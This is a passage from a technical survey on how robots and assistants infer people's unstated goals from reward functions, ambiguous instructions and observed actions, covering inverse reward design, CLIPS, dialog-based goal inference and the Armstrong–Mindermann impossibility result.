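Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that their theorem rules out inverse reward design, which looks for a single true reward function behind the one a person wrote. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function for the terrain she has in mind. The robot later encounters lava, which she never considered, and the function assigns it an arbitrary value.

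Their solution is to treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants, and to interpret it in the training world, meaning the world she wrote it for. Let w̃ be the weights that she gave to features such as grass and dirt, and w* the weights that express what she really wants. Let φ̃ be the average amount of each feature that the robot would encounter in the training world if it followed w̃. The probability that Alice writes w̃ is then

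P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃).

Under the formula, the designer is more likely to write a reward function if the behaviour it produces in the training world is good by her own standards. The parameter β controls how good a designer she is, and Bayes' rule turns the formula into a probability for each possible w*.

The training world contains no lava, so the amount of lava in φ̃ is zero whatever reward function she writes. Her reward function therefore gives the robot no information about lava, and the robot keeps its earlier beliefs about it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), in restating the method, points out that the true reward doesn't have to be one she could have written. To plan cautiously, the robot samples possible reward functions and chooses a path that does well under the worst of them, which usually means going round the lava.

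Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to conversation. People who hear that some of the apples are red infer that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. We can't draw that kind of inference from Alice's silence about lava or the tourist's silence about the metro, because neither had a reason to mention it. In both cases, the listener has to know what the speaker had in mind before treating an omission as a sign of indifference.

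In simulations, the cautious robot largely avoided lava that made up 5% of the test map, even when it had no feature for lava and saw only raw measurements of each cell. It did less well when a classifier first sorted every cell into one of the familiar terrains. The behaviour it had to explain then depended on the classifier's labels, which made it harder to find a matching reward for the raw measurements. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the same caution would make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They expect that asking the designer further questions will solve this problem.

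The two-switch example is a weaker objection to inverse reward design than Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest. Inverse reward design attaches rewards to states, so a robot that interpreted the supervisor's function in the human model could infer a preference for the safe state and press the correct switch. The guard robot is a real counterexample, because the person's wish doesn't correspond to any reward for being in a particular room.

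### Finding what might be required or forbidden

Mechergui and Sreedharan infer expectations directly, by assuming that the human would accept any policy that is optimal in the human model, since the human chose the reward function on that basis. So the human can't be forbidding a state that some optimal policy visits, or requiring a state that some optimal policy skips.

| Optimal policies in the human model that visit the state | Example for the tourist | What the human may want |
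|---|---|---|
| All of them | The bridge | The robot must visit it |
| Some of them | One of two equally quick streets | Neither |
| None of them | The metro | The robot must avoid it |

The robot sorts the states with linear programs, which maximise a weighted sum of variables under constraints that are also weighted sums. The variables here are the frequencies x(s, a) with which the robot takes action a in state s. Finding an optimal policy means maximising

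Σ x(s, a) r(s, a),

where r is the reward, subject to the condition that for every state s

Σₐ x(s, a) = δ(s, s₀) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) T(s′, a′, s).

The term δ(s, s₀) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for all others. The condition ensures that the robot can be in a state only if it started there or arrived from another one.

The robot first solves this program in the human model to find the value of an optimal policy. Then it runs two tests on each state, both restricted to policies with that value:

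1. Find the policy that visits the state most often. If its frequency is zero, no optimal policy visits the state, so the human may have forbidden it.
2. Look for a policy that never visits the state. If there is none, every optimal policy visits it, so the human may require it.

When every optimal policy reaches the goal, the possibly required states include all the bottlenecks. They can also include states that are avoidable but lie on every optimal route. This helps the tourist who expected a sensible guide to walk through the market, if the market street is quicker.

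The lists are very sensitive to ties. Suppose a robot crosses an open 11×11 grid from one corner to the opposite one, moving horizontally or vertically. All 121 cells lie on some shortest route, so none can be forbidden, and only the two corners can be required. But if tiny differences in reward make one of these routes the best, its 21 cells become possibly required and the other 100 possibly forbidden. The human is unlikely to have meant so much by such small differences.

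Mechergui and Sreedharan also outline a version for humans who don't always identify the best policy. It considers every policy the human might plausibly expect, including some slightly worse than the best. A state may be required if at least one of these policies visits it, and may be forbidden if at least one avoids it. This protects a human who had one particular route in mind, but in the open grid almost every cell would count as both possibly required and possibly forbidden, so the robot would have much more to ask about.

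### An error in the published program

With both lists in hand, the robot uses its own model to look for a policy that visits every possibly required state and no possibly forbidden one. If it can't find one, it looks for a compromise and asks the human about the states where the compromise falls short. Each listed state has a variable d, which can't be negative and measures the shortfall, and the linear program makes the sum of these variables as small as possible. The published constraints are

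x(s) − d = 0 for each possibly forbidden state, and

x(s) + d ≥ 0 for each possibly required state.

The first constraint makes d equal to how often the robot visits a state that it may have to avoid. The second has no effect, because neither x(s) nor d can be negative and their sum is at least zero for every policy. Since d can stay at zero even if the robot never visits the state, the robot would never ask about a required state. The constraint for states that the human has confirmed as required, x(s) ≥ 0, also has no effect. Since the program leaves out the human's reward function, a guide that never left the hotel would satisfy it.

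The constraint should require the sum to be at least some small positive number ε, because a linear program can't express "strictly greater than zero". The designer has to choose an ε small enough to count late visits. If γ is 0.9, a state that the robot visits once, after 20 steps, has a frequency of only about 0.12, so a larger ε would make that visit look like a failure.

The printed procedure contains another error. If the last question empties both lists, the robot reports that there is no solution, without checking whether it can satisfy the wishes the human has confirmed. Mechergui and Sreedharan may have used correct versions in their experiments, but their guarantee that the robot never violates an expectation doesn't follow from the procedure as printed.

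### How the methods compared

They tested the algorithm in five grid domains, with four grid sizes and five random versions of each. In one domain, for example, the robot can use a moving walkway that the human doesn't know about. The algorithm asked between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, depending on the domain and size, and took less than four minutes even on the largest grids. They compared it with two other methods. One was a modified form of inverse reward design, which asks no questions, so they measured its success by the number of expectations it violated. These are the averages for the largest grid in each domain.

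| Domain and grid | Questions asked by the algorithm | Expectations violated by modified inverse reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Walkway, 11×11 | 14.25 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles, 11×11 | 11.75 | 6 |
| Four Rooms, 12×12 | 4.44 | 1 |
| Puddle, 11×11 | 2.44 | 1.3 |
| Maze, 9×9 | 7.5 | 1.42 |

The numbers of questions are modest for grids with 81 to 144 cells, though the table doesn't list how many cells were initially on the lists. The comparison with inverse reward design is less informative. Mechergui and Sreedharan left out the core of that method, the step that infers a probability for each reward function. Instead, they gave a high reward to every possibly required state and a negative reward to every possibly forbidden state, and planned with those rewards. The violations show that a robot with these lists often needs to ask questions, but not how well the original method, with its cautious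 planning, would have done.

The other method compared, minimax-regret querying, solved no problems within the 30-minute limit. It ran out of time listing the policies that might turn out to be best, and the number of these can grow exponentially.

### Asking about side effects without a human model

Minimax-regret querying was also designed for a different purpose. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh describe an agent that already has a safe plan and may interrupt its user once to look for a better one. The agent has no model of the user's beliefs. It divides the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change and unknown ones it would have to ask about.

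In their example, the agent has to turn off a switch. The quickest path would dirty a carpet. Other paths involve opening a door, and some of these also involve moving a box that might contain something fragile. To find out which unknown features matter, the agent first works out the best plan under different combinations of permissions, then keeps only the features that at least one of these plans changes. It excludes another box and another door because no best plan changes them.

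The agent then chooses the question with the smallest worst-case regret. Suppose it has a slow plan that changes nothing, and it can ask about only one feature. Crossing the carpet would save ten steps and opening the door would save six, while moving a box helps only if the door may be opened too. If the agent asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the user forbids crossing it but would have allowed opening the door, so the agent takes six extra steps. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the user would have allowed only the carpet, which means ten extra steps, so it should ask about the carpet.

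This method chooses its question by how much a permission is worth. Tulli and colleagues' robot first tries to keep the number of questions low, and only then considers how good the resulting route is. The expectation-aligned robot doesn't consider route quality at all. In 1,500 simulated trials on a 6×6 grid with ten carpets, Zhang, Durfee and Singh's algorithm matched an exhaustive search for the best question and took less time. A greedy heuristic did about as well for short questions but fell behind when the agent could ask about more carpets at once. Mechergui and Sreedharan's tests, in which every feature was unknown and there might be no safe plan to start from, were much harder for Zhang, Durfee and Singh's method.

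A human model would make some of these questions unnecessary. If the user knows about the carpet and expects the quickest path to cross it, the agent can infer from their request that they accept a dirty carpet. If they don't know about the carpet, the agent can't infer this and should ask.

### How people write rewards

All inference from a reward function depends on how people write one. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed experts in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards by trial and error, in a controlled study that imitated their usual working conditions. An accurate reward would often be 1 for success and 0 otherwise, but agents struggle to learn from such rare feedback, so designers tend to replace it. The experts typically judged how good each action was in each state, considering each pair separately. Because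 the agent maximises the total reward over time, a reward function written this way can describe the wrong task.

Suppose a designer gives the guide one point each time it crosses the bridge, because that is progress, and five for reaching the museum, which ends the trip. Each number seems reasonable by itself. But if each crossing takes one step and γ is 0.95, a guide that crosses back and forth forever earns 20 points, while one that crosses once and goes on to the museum earns 5.75. So no optimal policy reaches the museum, even in the human model. Mechergui and Sreedharan's tests would therefore classify the museum as possibly forbidden and rule out that the tourist needs to go there.

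The assumption that the reward function is human-sufficient fails here. It corresponds to the assumption that a person's plan would work in the world they imagine, but it seems riskier. People can follow a short plan step by step in their heads, but they can't easily foresee which policy will have the highest total reward. Booth and colleagues also found that designers fit their rewards too closely to the learning algorithm they use. A high reward for some state may therefore mean only that the reward helped a particular program learn.

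### Evidence in the surroundings

A robot can also learn about unstated wishes from a room it has just entered. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah and colleagues (2019) assume that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. Suppose the tea robot finds a full tin of poor leaves within easy reach and a half-empty tin of good ones on the top shelf. Somebody has repeatedly made the effort to fetch the good leaves, which suggests that they matter, even if the user's request mentions only tea.

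Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, simulates what people might have done before the robot arrived to infer reward functions under which approximately rational people would probably have left the world in its present state. Shah and colleagues use it to avoid side effects and to infer tasks that the robot should do without being asked. This goes further than a rule of leaving everything as it is, which would protect the tins but never lead the robot to choose between them.

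Simulating every possible past is feasible only in small grid worlds. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaces the exhaustive calculation with learned models that run human actions backwards from the present state. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, the algorithm could reproduce a specific skill given a single state from an expert's performance of it.

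This evidence is useful for wishes that people leave out because they think a problem can't arise, since nobody has to foresee what the robot might do. But it covers only preferences that leave a trace. Shah and colleagues give the example of carpets, which look the same whether or not people mind walking on them. The state of a room also reflects the habits of everyone who has used it, and the person making the request may not be one of them. If the good leaves belong to a flatmate, the half-empty tin is misleading evidence about what this user wants in their tea.

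## How can an ambiguous instruction be combined with the human's own actions?

People often ask for help in the middle of a task. A cook holding a carton of milk may ask "can you pass me the tea?" without saying which tea, because the milk makes that fairly clear. A robot that watches as well as listens has two sources of evidence about the same goal, and can use either one to resolve ambiguity in the other.

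*Analyzing Intention in Utterances* (Allen and Perrault, 1980) describes a traveller who says "the 3:15 train to Windsor?" to a station clerk, who answers "gate 10". The clerk assumes that people at the information desk want either to board a train or to meet one. The train to Windsor is leaving, so this traveller probably wants to board it. To do that, they need to be at the right gate at the right time. They already know the time, so the clerk tells them the gate. When another traveller asks only what time the Montreal train leaves, the clerk gives both the time and the gate.

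The method depends on treating speech as a kind of action, which is also where Allen and Perrault's *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts* starts. If a question is a step in a plan, the listener can look for a plan that would explain it. But like the other conversational programs Pollack criticised, the clerk program assumes that both parties share the same beliefs about what actions require and achieve.

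### Watching someone and being told something

The cook takes out the milk to use it but speaks to be understood, so the robot has to do what Kautz calls keyhole recognition on the action and intended recognition on the speech at the same time. *A Plan-based Theory of Speech Acts* gives the example of someone who says "my toe is turning blue" to the person standing on their foot. The remark works as a request only if the listener realises that the speaker made it for that purpose. An observer might learn a lot from the noise of a door slamming by accident, but the noise isn't communication because nobody made it to be understood.

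In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, which extends a 2007 paper with the same title, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) study an assistant that infers a person's goal only by watching them act. The goal comes from a finite list, and the assistant sees the state of the world and everything the person does. The person and the assistant take turns acting. The assistant models the person with a policy that gives the probability of each action for a given state and goal, and it updates its beliefs about the goal from the actions it observes. Fern and colleagues call this problem a hidden-goal MDP and prove that acting optimally in one is PSPACE-complete even when every action has a predictable result.

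A restricted version of the problem is much easier. Suppose a user is looking for a folder to save a file in, and before each click the assistant prepares the one it rates most likely. A right guess saves the user some effort, and a wrong guess loses only that saving. Assume also that a user with a given goal always clicks in the same way. Whenever the assistant is wrong, the user has done something it gave at most a 50% chance, so the probability it gives to the true goal at least doubles. With 16 equally likely folders, that probability starts at 1/16 and can double only four times, so the assistant makes at most four wrong guesses. In tests with people in two game-like environments, Fern and colleagues' assistants substantially reduced users' work.

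The user in this model has no reason to help the assistant understand. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models the person and the robot as players in the same game. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the person can earn more reward by teaching the robot.

In their example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth 1. The robot would then infer a preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the person loses 0.02 on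 their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Under the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between about 0.45 and 0.55.

Efficient behaviour can therefore be a poor way to convey a goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this on a navigation task with 500 randomly chosen rewards. An efficient demonstrator went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A teaching demonstrator visited other valuable areas too, and the robot did significantly better afterwards. Both demonstrators were programs, so the experiment doesn't show how often people teach this way.

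### Learning from a plan that fails

The cook may also make mistakes. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* examines an agent in a maze with three coloured gems, some behind locked doors, where each key works only once. In one sequence, the agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, without realising that it needed to collect two other keys first, so it can no longer reach the gem.

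The Ramírez–Geffner method would rule out the blue gem at this point. No successful plan for that gem includes wasting the key, so c(G, O) is infinite and the likelihood is zero. Yet the wasted key is good evidence that the agent wanted the blue gem, because the agent had little other reason to open that door.

The alternative is to model people as planners who stop thinking before they have a complete plan. Sequential inverse plan search, the method in the paper, assumes that the agent repeats three steps:

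1. Draw a random search budget, which is the number of possible states it will consider. With the settings in the main tests, the average is 38.
2. Search from the present state, usually exploring the states that seem cheapest to reach and closest to the goal, and stop when the budget runs out.
3. Carry out the partial plan that leads to the most promising state found, then plan again when it ends or something unexpected happens.

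The budget limits how many states the agent can consider, not how many steps ahead it can look, so the same agent may see far down a corridor but miss a trap two steps away in a room with many exits.

The observer infers the goal from the agent's actions. It keeps a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan, and gives more weight to those that match what the agent does. It extends a hypothetical plan only when the agent's actions go past the end of it, so it does not have to solve the whole maze for every goal in advance.

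In a pilot study, eight people watched ten sequences in the maze, six of them inefficient or failed, and judged which gem the agent wanted. The method's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with their average judgements, compared with 0.51 for a form of Bayesian inverse planning that treats each action as a noisy choice by someone who knows the best route. In one sequence, the agent turned back to fetch a second key that it needed for the blue gem. People and the new method both switched to the blue gem, but the comparison method still gave the yellow gem a higher probability because, under its assumptions, turning back could be a random slip.

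The method was less impressive when judged by the true goal. Three quarters of the way through each sequence, it ranked the right gem first 74% of the time. The ordinary comparison method did so 33% of the time, no better than guessing, but a version that saw the sequences in advance scored 80%. The inefficient test sequences also came from the same model of planning that the method assumes, so a separate test on sequences from five people is better evidence. In that test, the method was right 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in a block-stacking task.

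Unlike the tea drinker, the agent in the maze has no false beliefs. It knows where every key and door is but doesn't think far enough ahead. If the user's plan left out the sugar, the upper bound would rule out "sweet tea", but a robot that used this method could keep it as a possible goal. The robot would do worse with the ladder, because it simulates the user's planning in the real world instead of the one the user imagines.

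### Adding an ambiguous request

The simplest way to combine words and actions is to multiply their likelihoods. For an instruction u and observed actions a₁ to aₜ, *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023) in effect uses

P(g | u, a₁, …, aₜ) ∝ P(g) × P(u | g) × P(a₁ | g) × … × P(aₜ | g).

Suppose the cook is making black tea with milk, green tea without milk, or porridge, and the robot considers these equally likely. The cook takes the milk out of the fridge and says "can you pass me the tea?" The table gives invented but plausible likelihoods and the probabilities that follow from them.

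| Goal | Likelihood of the request | Likelihood of taking the milk | Probability after the request only | Probability after the milk only | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black tea with milk | 0.4 | 0.5 | 49% | 49% | 92% |
| Green tea | 0.4 | 0.02 | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Porridge | 0.02 | 0.5 | 2% | 49% | 5% |

The request fits two kinds of tea, and the milk fits black tea and porridge. Only black tea fits both. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.2 for black tea and 0.008 and 0.01 for the other two goals, so the probability of black tea is 0.2/0.218, or about 92%. The robot should pass the black tea, even though the cook didn't specify which kind.

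Multiplying the probabilities of the words and the action is correct only if the two are independent for a given goal. They aren't quite independent when people want to be understood. A cook who wasn't visibly holding milk might have said "the black tea", so the short request and the milk together are stronger evidence than you would get by multiplying.

### Inferring a joint plan

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) replaces the invented numbers with a model of how the person decides what to do and say. The system, called CLIPS, assumes that the person has a goal from a known list and that the person works out a joint plan for themselves and the assistant. The person then carries out their own part and may describe a few important steps.

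To find the likelihood of a sentence under a possible goal, the system simulates the joint plan for that goal for a limited number of steps. It selects the important actions, such as picking up a key, and lists short formal commands that each contain a few of them. A language model, given several examples of commands paired with sentences, then estimates how probable the person's exact words are as a translation of each command. The system averages these probabilities to get the likelihood of the sentence. This keeps language processing separate from planning, so the language model does not have to infer the goal itself.

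If the assistant has been standing still and treats its own inaction as part of the joint plan, it would conclude that the person wants something they can get without help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid this error by updating only on what the person does and says. An outside observer watching two people cooperate could learn from both people's actions.

The assistant acts while it is still uncertain of the goal. For each action it could take, it estimates the remaining cost under every possible goal, weights these costs by the probabilities of the goals, and chooses the action with the lowest average. In one problem with two red doors, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door. The robot unlocks the one that leads to both the blue gem and the green gem, which helps whichever gem the person wants.

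This calculation assumes that all uncertainty about the goal will disappear after the next step, so a question would take time and appear to bring no benefit. CLIPS therefore never asks one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that people ask questions when they are confused, and suggest a planner that considers what each action would reveal.

### How well the combination worked

The experiments used 30 problems set in a maze with doors, keys and four gems, and 25 set in a simulated home with 6 to 12 possible tasks. In each, the assistant watched a person act, received one or more instructions, and then had to help. One hundred people each judged 15 maze problems, saying which gems the person in the maze might want and how the assistant should help. The baselines included versions of CLIPS that ignored either the actions or the instructions, and "literal" assistants that carried out the instruction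 without considering the goal. Another baseline was GPT-4V, an OpenAI model for text and images, which saw the last frame of each animation.

For the maze, the table gives the average probability that each assigned to the true goal. Precision is the share of the offered help that was correct, and recall is the share of the correct help that was offered.

| Maze problems | Probability of the true goal | Precision | Recall |
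|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Human judges | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Literal, most efficient reading | n/a | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

With four gems, guessing would give the true goal a probability of 0.25, so the actions alone gave the assistant very little information. But when CLIPS combined them with the words, the probability rose from 0.55 for words alone to 0.74. In the simulated home, the probability was 0.63 with both, 0.37 with words alone and 0.25 with actions alone. The other assistants' plans took 26% to 68% longer to reach the goal than those of CLIPS.

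CLIPS's outputs also correlated closely with the human judges' answers, at 0.93 for goals and 0.96 for help. The typical judge's correlation with the group average was slightly lower, at 0.85 and 0.87, although individual answers are always noisier than an average.

In some of the problems, the person makes a partial request, like the tea drinker's. In one, the person asks for a red key but needs two to reach the red gem, and CLIPS picks up both. In another, the person puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", and a good assistant has to infer that this means three of each. CLIPS can add what the person left out because it first infers the goal and then plans for the whole goal.

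The researchers chose problems in which the context matters, so the literal assistants were bound to struggle. The comparison with the words-only version is more informative, because that version differs from CLIPS only in ignoring the actions. GPT-4V's result is little evidence about newer models, and GPT-4V had less information than the human judges, who saw the whole animation. The experiment also doesn't test the harder case of many possible goals, because CLIPS checks every goal on a short list.

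### What the human knows about the world

These methods all hide the goal from the robot, but they differ in what they assume about the person's knowledge.

| Method | What the person knows | Mistakes the method allows for |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-goal assistance | Unspecified, since a policy stands in for the person | Any that the policy includes |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | The reward, the current state and how actions work | None in the optimal solution |
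| Sequential inverse plan search | The current state and how actions work | Stopping the search too soon |
| CLIPS | The current state and what both parties can do | Choosing a somewhat inefficient action |

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes the person in that framework as a "full information agent" and uses this assumption to solve larger problems. It also relaxes the requirement that the person be rational, so the person can choose badly, but it still assumes they have nothing left to learn about the world.

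Hidden-goal assistance looks more flexible, because a policy could describe a neighbour who walks to a closed shop without mentioning what the neighbour believes. But in the basic version the policy depends only on the goal and the present state of the world, so it would predict that a neighbour who found the shop closed and went home would set off for it again. Fern and colleagues note that more complex models of the person are possible. Their assistant also initially expects near-rational behaviour, so it would need to see a lot of the neighbour's behaviour before it stopped misinterpreting the walk.

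CLIPS would have trouble with the tea drinker's request to use the ladder, because it compares the request with joint plans that the human and robot can actually carry out, and the robot doesn't climb in any of them. The language model would still give the request a small probability under every goal, but the ranking of goals would depend on which feasible command the wording happened to resemble. To fix this, the robot could compute the joint plans in the human model, infer the goal from them, and then plan its own part in the robot model. This would combine CLIPS with Mechergui and Sreedharan's simulation of the human's plan, but the robot would need to know the human model.

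### Goals that emerge in conversation

A list of goals fixed in advance is a poor fit for ordinary conversation. One alternative is to generate possible goals from the evidence. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), for example, an observer who sees someone put the letter block I on top of N considers that the person may be spelling "pink". The paper's program then tests these possible goals by inverse planning.

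Ma, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, do something similar with sentences. Their assistant keeps a list of possible goals in plain English, such as "I want cocoa" and "I want noodles". To update their probabilities, it asks a language model to play a person with each goal and measures how likely that person is to say what the user just said. Someone who wants cocoa is more likely to say "I'd like something sweet" than someone who wants noodles, so that sentence raises the probability of cocoa.

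The list also includes an "Unspecified" entry, for which the language model plays a person with no particular goal. If the user says "I'd like something refreshing", this entry fits the request better than cocoa or noodles, so the assistant prompts the model to suggest new goals. The assistant also removes goals that have become unlikely or irrelevant.

This method doesn't model how the person thinks the world works, but it may still handle some mistaken requests better than CLIPS, because the imagined speaker can ask for things the robot can't do. For example, someone who wants good leaves from the top shelf may well mention a ladder even if the robot can't climb one. Ma and colleagues didn't test such cases.

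The tests covered ten shopping tasks and five household tasks, with a language model playing the user. Human judges rated the new method's results significantly higher than those of a version that picked the most likely goal by prompting, without calculating likelihoods, but not significantly higher than those of a simpler assistant that kept no list of goals and acted on the conversation so far. Language models acting as judges preferred the new method to the simpler assistant in the shopping tasks but not in the household tasks.

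The inference did much better when tested in isolation, with 94.4% correct using a small model, but this test was far easier than working out what someone wants from an indirect remark. The "utterance" was the right answer to a multiple-choice question and the candidate goals were rewordings of the five options, so the program only had to match the answer to its rewording.

Goals can also change as people talk. In the follow-up, *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) describe a user who starts with "buy cake ingredients", narrows this to "vanilla cake for 12", and adds "no dairy" after a question. They represent the user's wishes as a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change, and extend cooperative inverse reinforcement learning to allow for this. The new version of the assistant asks a language model which of two sets of goals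 is more likely given the conversation, repeats this for other pairs, and ranks the sets by how often the model picks them.

In tests on shopping, household tasks and coding, at least one version of the assistant equalled or beat the baselines on task performance, at a slightly higher cost per round. Language models gave most of the scores, but a small comparison with human raters produced similar rankings. The assistant's large advantage in "interpretability" is less meaningful, because the scoring rules penalised any system that didn't display its goals, and the baselines didn't display theirs.

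Inferring a goal involves generating candidates and ranking them, and better ranking can't help if the right goal isn't among the candidates. In a test on 30 multiple-choice questions, when the candidates included rewordings of the right answer, pairwise comparison chose one of them every time, while asking a model to pick the likeliest candidate worked about 60% of the time. When the program had to generate the candidates itself, pairwise comparison was right only 33% of the time, about the same as a model that simply answered the question (37%).

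## Can goals be separated from beliefs when the human's model is unknown?

Simulating a person's plan works only if the robot knows what the person believes, or has a set of possible human models that includes the right one. A larger set is more likely to include the right model, but it loosens the upper bound on the goal. A robot with no such set has to infer both the beliefs and the goal from the same behaviour, which often fits more than one combination of the two.

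### Two doors

Suppose a kitchen has tea behind the left pantry door and coffee behind the right one, and the robot has this information. A person reaches for the left door. They may want tea and know where it is, or they may want coffee and think it is on the left.

| What the person believes | What they want | Door they should choose |
|---|---|---|
| Tea left, coffee right (true) | Tea | Left |
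| Tea left, coffee right (true) | Coffee | Right |
| Coffee left, tea right (false) | Tea | Right |
| Coffee left, tea right (false) | Coffee | Left |

A person who wants tea and has a true belief would take the same action as one who wants coffee and has a false belief. *MMToM-QA* (2024), a set of test questions about what people in household scenes believe and want, avoids this ambiguity by giving the person's goal and asking about their belief, or the other way round.

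A robot that knows neither can still assign probabilities. For a person whose beliefs don't change, the formula in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) reduces to

P(g, b | a₁, …, aₜ) ∝ P(g) × P(b) × P(a₁ | b, g) × … × P(aₜ | b, g),

where g is the goal and b the belief. Suppose the robot considers tea and coffee equally likely and gives the person a 90% chance of knowing where things are. Suppose also that people choose the door they believe is right 95% of the time. After seeing the person reach for the left door once, the robot gives tea a probability of 86%. After a second time, the figure is almost 90%, and it never goes higher, however often the person reaches for that door without seeing inside. That limit is just the robot's initial confidence that the person knows where things are. If it had started at 50%, the probability of tea would have stayed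 at 50% too.

The person's next action would usually show whether their goal or a mistaken belief explains their choice. Someone who opens the left door, sees tea, closes it and tries the other door probably wanted coffee. But if nobody has carried out the plan, the robot has no such reaction to observe. The tea drinker never tests their belief about the ladder, so they never have to react to what they find.

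### Why any behaviour fits any goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which maps a reward function to a policy. The planner contains everything that connects wishes to actions, including biases, reasoning errors and false beliefs such as the one about the doors. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π.

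They prove that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner produces π when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, since a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π. Several other odd pairs of planner and reward function also fit the policy perfectly.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the person at the left door |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and follows π | 0 for everything | They want nothing and always act this way |
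| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | They want to open the left door for its own sake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | They hate opening the left door and always do what they hate most |

Every sensible pair (p, R) also has an opposite, (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Both pairs produce the same behaviour, but the opposite pair describes a person who has the reverse goals and whose plans systematically work against them.

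More observation doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes the robot knows what the person would do in every state. Answers to questions are also behaviour, so the tea robot can learn from the user's answers only because the formal problem assumes they are correct.

Machine learning researchers usually respond by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any compatible pair must contain enough information to produce π. The pairs in the table contain almost nothing else, so their programs are about as short as a compatible pair's can be. The opposite pair's program needs only a few extra symbols to reverse two signs.

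The true pair is probably longer, because it has to specify how far each bias affects the person in each situation. This last step is an informal argument, not a proof, and it assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the true pair is a single symbol. If the argument is right, preferring short programs counts against the true pair. In the standard version, each extra bit halves the prior probability, so a true pair that is 20 bits longer starts out about a million times less likely than an absurd one. Observing more behaviour can't change this ratio, because both pairs predict the behaviour equally well.

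Armstrong and Mindermann also give a more ordinary example than the absurd pairs. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has one particular pair of cards. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think his confidence means he has the better hand. These goals are opposites, but as with the doors, each comes with a belief that makes the call sensible, so we can't tell which goal she has even if we assume she is rational.

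### What modest assumptions can do

People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone, so they don't conclude that the task is hopeless. They hope that a few such assumptions would let a robot infer the rest from enough data.

We can test this hope on the doors example by assuming that people usually open the door they believe leads to what they want. This rules out the person who wants nothing and the person who always does what they hate, but leaves both original pairs possible. Watching the same choice again adds nothing, as we saw from the earlier numbers.

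Choices made for a goal the robot has set do help, because the robot knows the goal and can infer the person's belief from the choice. Suppose the robot asks the person to point to the door they would open for tea, and they correctly point to the left one. If the robot initially gave them an even chance of knowing where things are, the probability that they know is now 95%. When they later reach for the left door on their own, the probability that they want tea is about 90%, compared with 50% without the test.

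The inference still assumes that people use the same beliefs and reasoning for tasks they are given as for their own, which behaviour can't confirm. This is much weaker than assuming their beliefs are true. It could fail if someone doesn't take the test seriously, or learns something between the test and the real choice.

### Learning beliefs from tasks with known goals

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, turn this idea into an algorithm for inferring a person's beliefs about how actions work. They call these beliefs the person's internal dynamics and model them as a Markov decision process transition function, T_H, which may differ from the true one.

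Like Baker and colleagues' model of inverse planning, the algorithm assumes that people favour actions with a higher expected value Q(s, a), but it calculates that value from the person's own beliefs:

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

Here V(s′) is the value the person expects from the next state onwards, and the expectation E uses T_H. Most earlier methods set T_H equal to the true dynamics and search for the R that best explains the person's actions. Reddy and colleagues instead give the person tasks with a known R and search for the T_H that best explains the actions. They then keep T_H fixed and infer what the person wants in new tasks.

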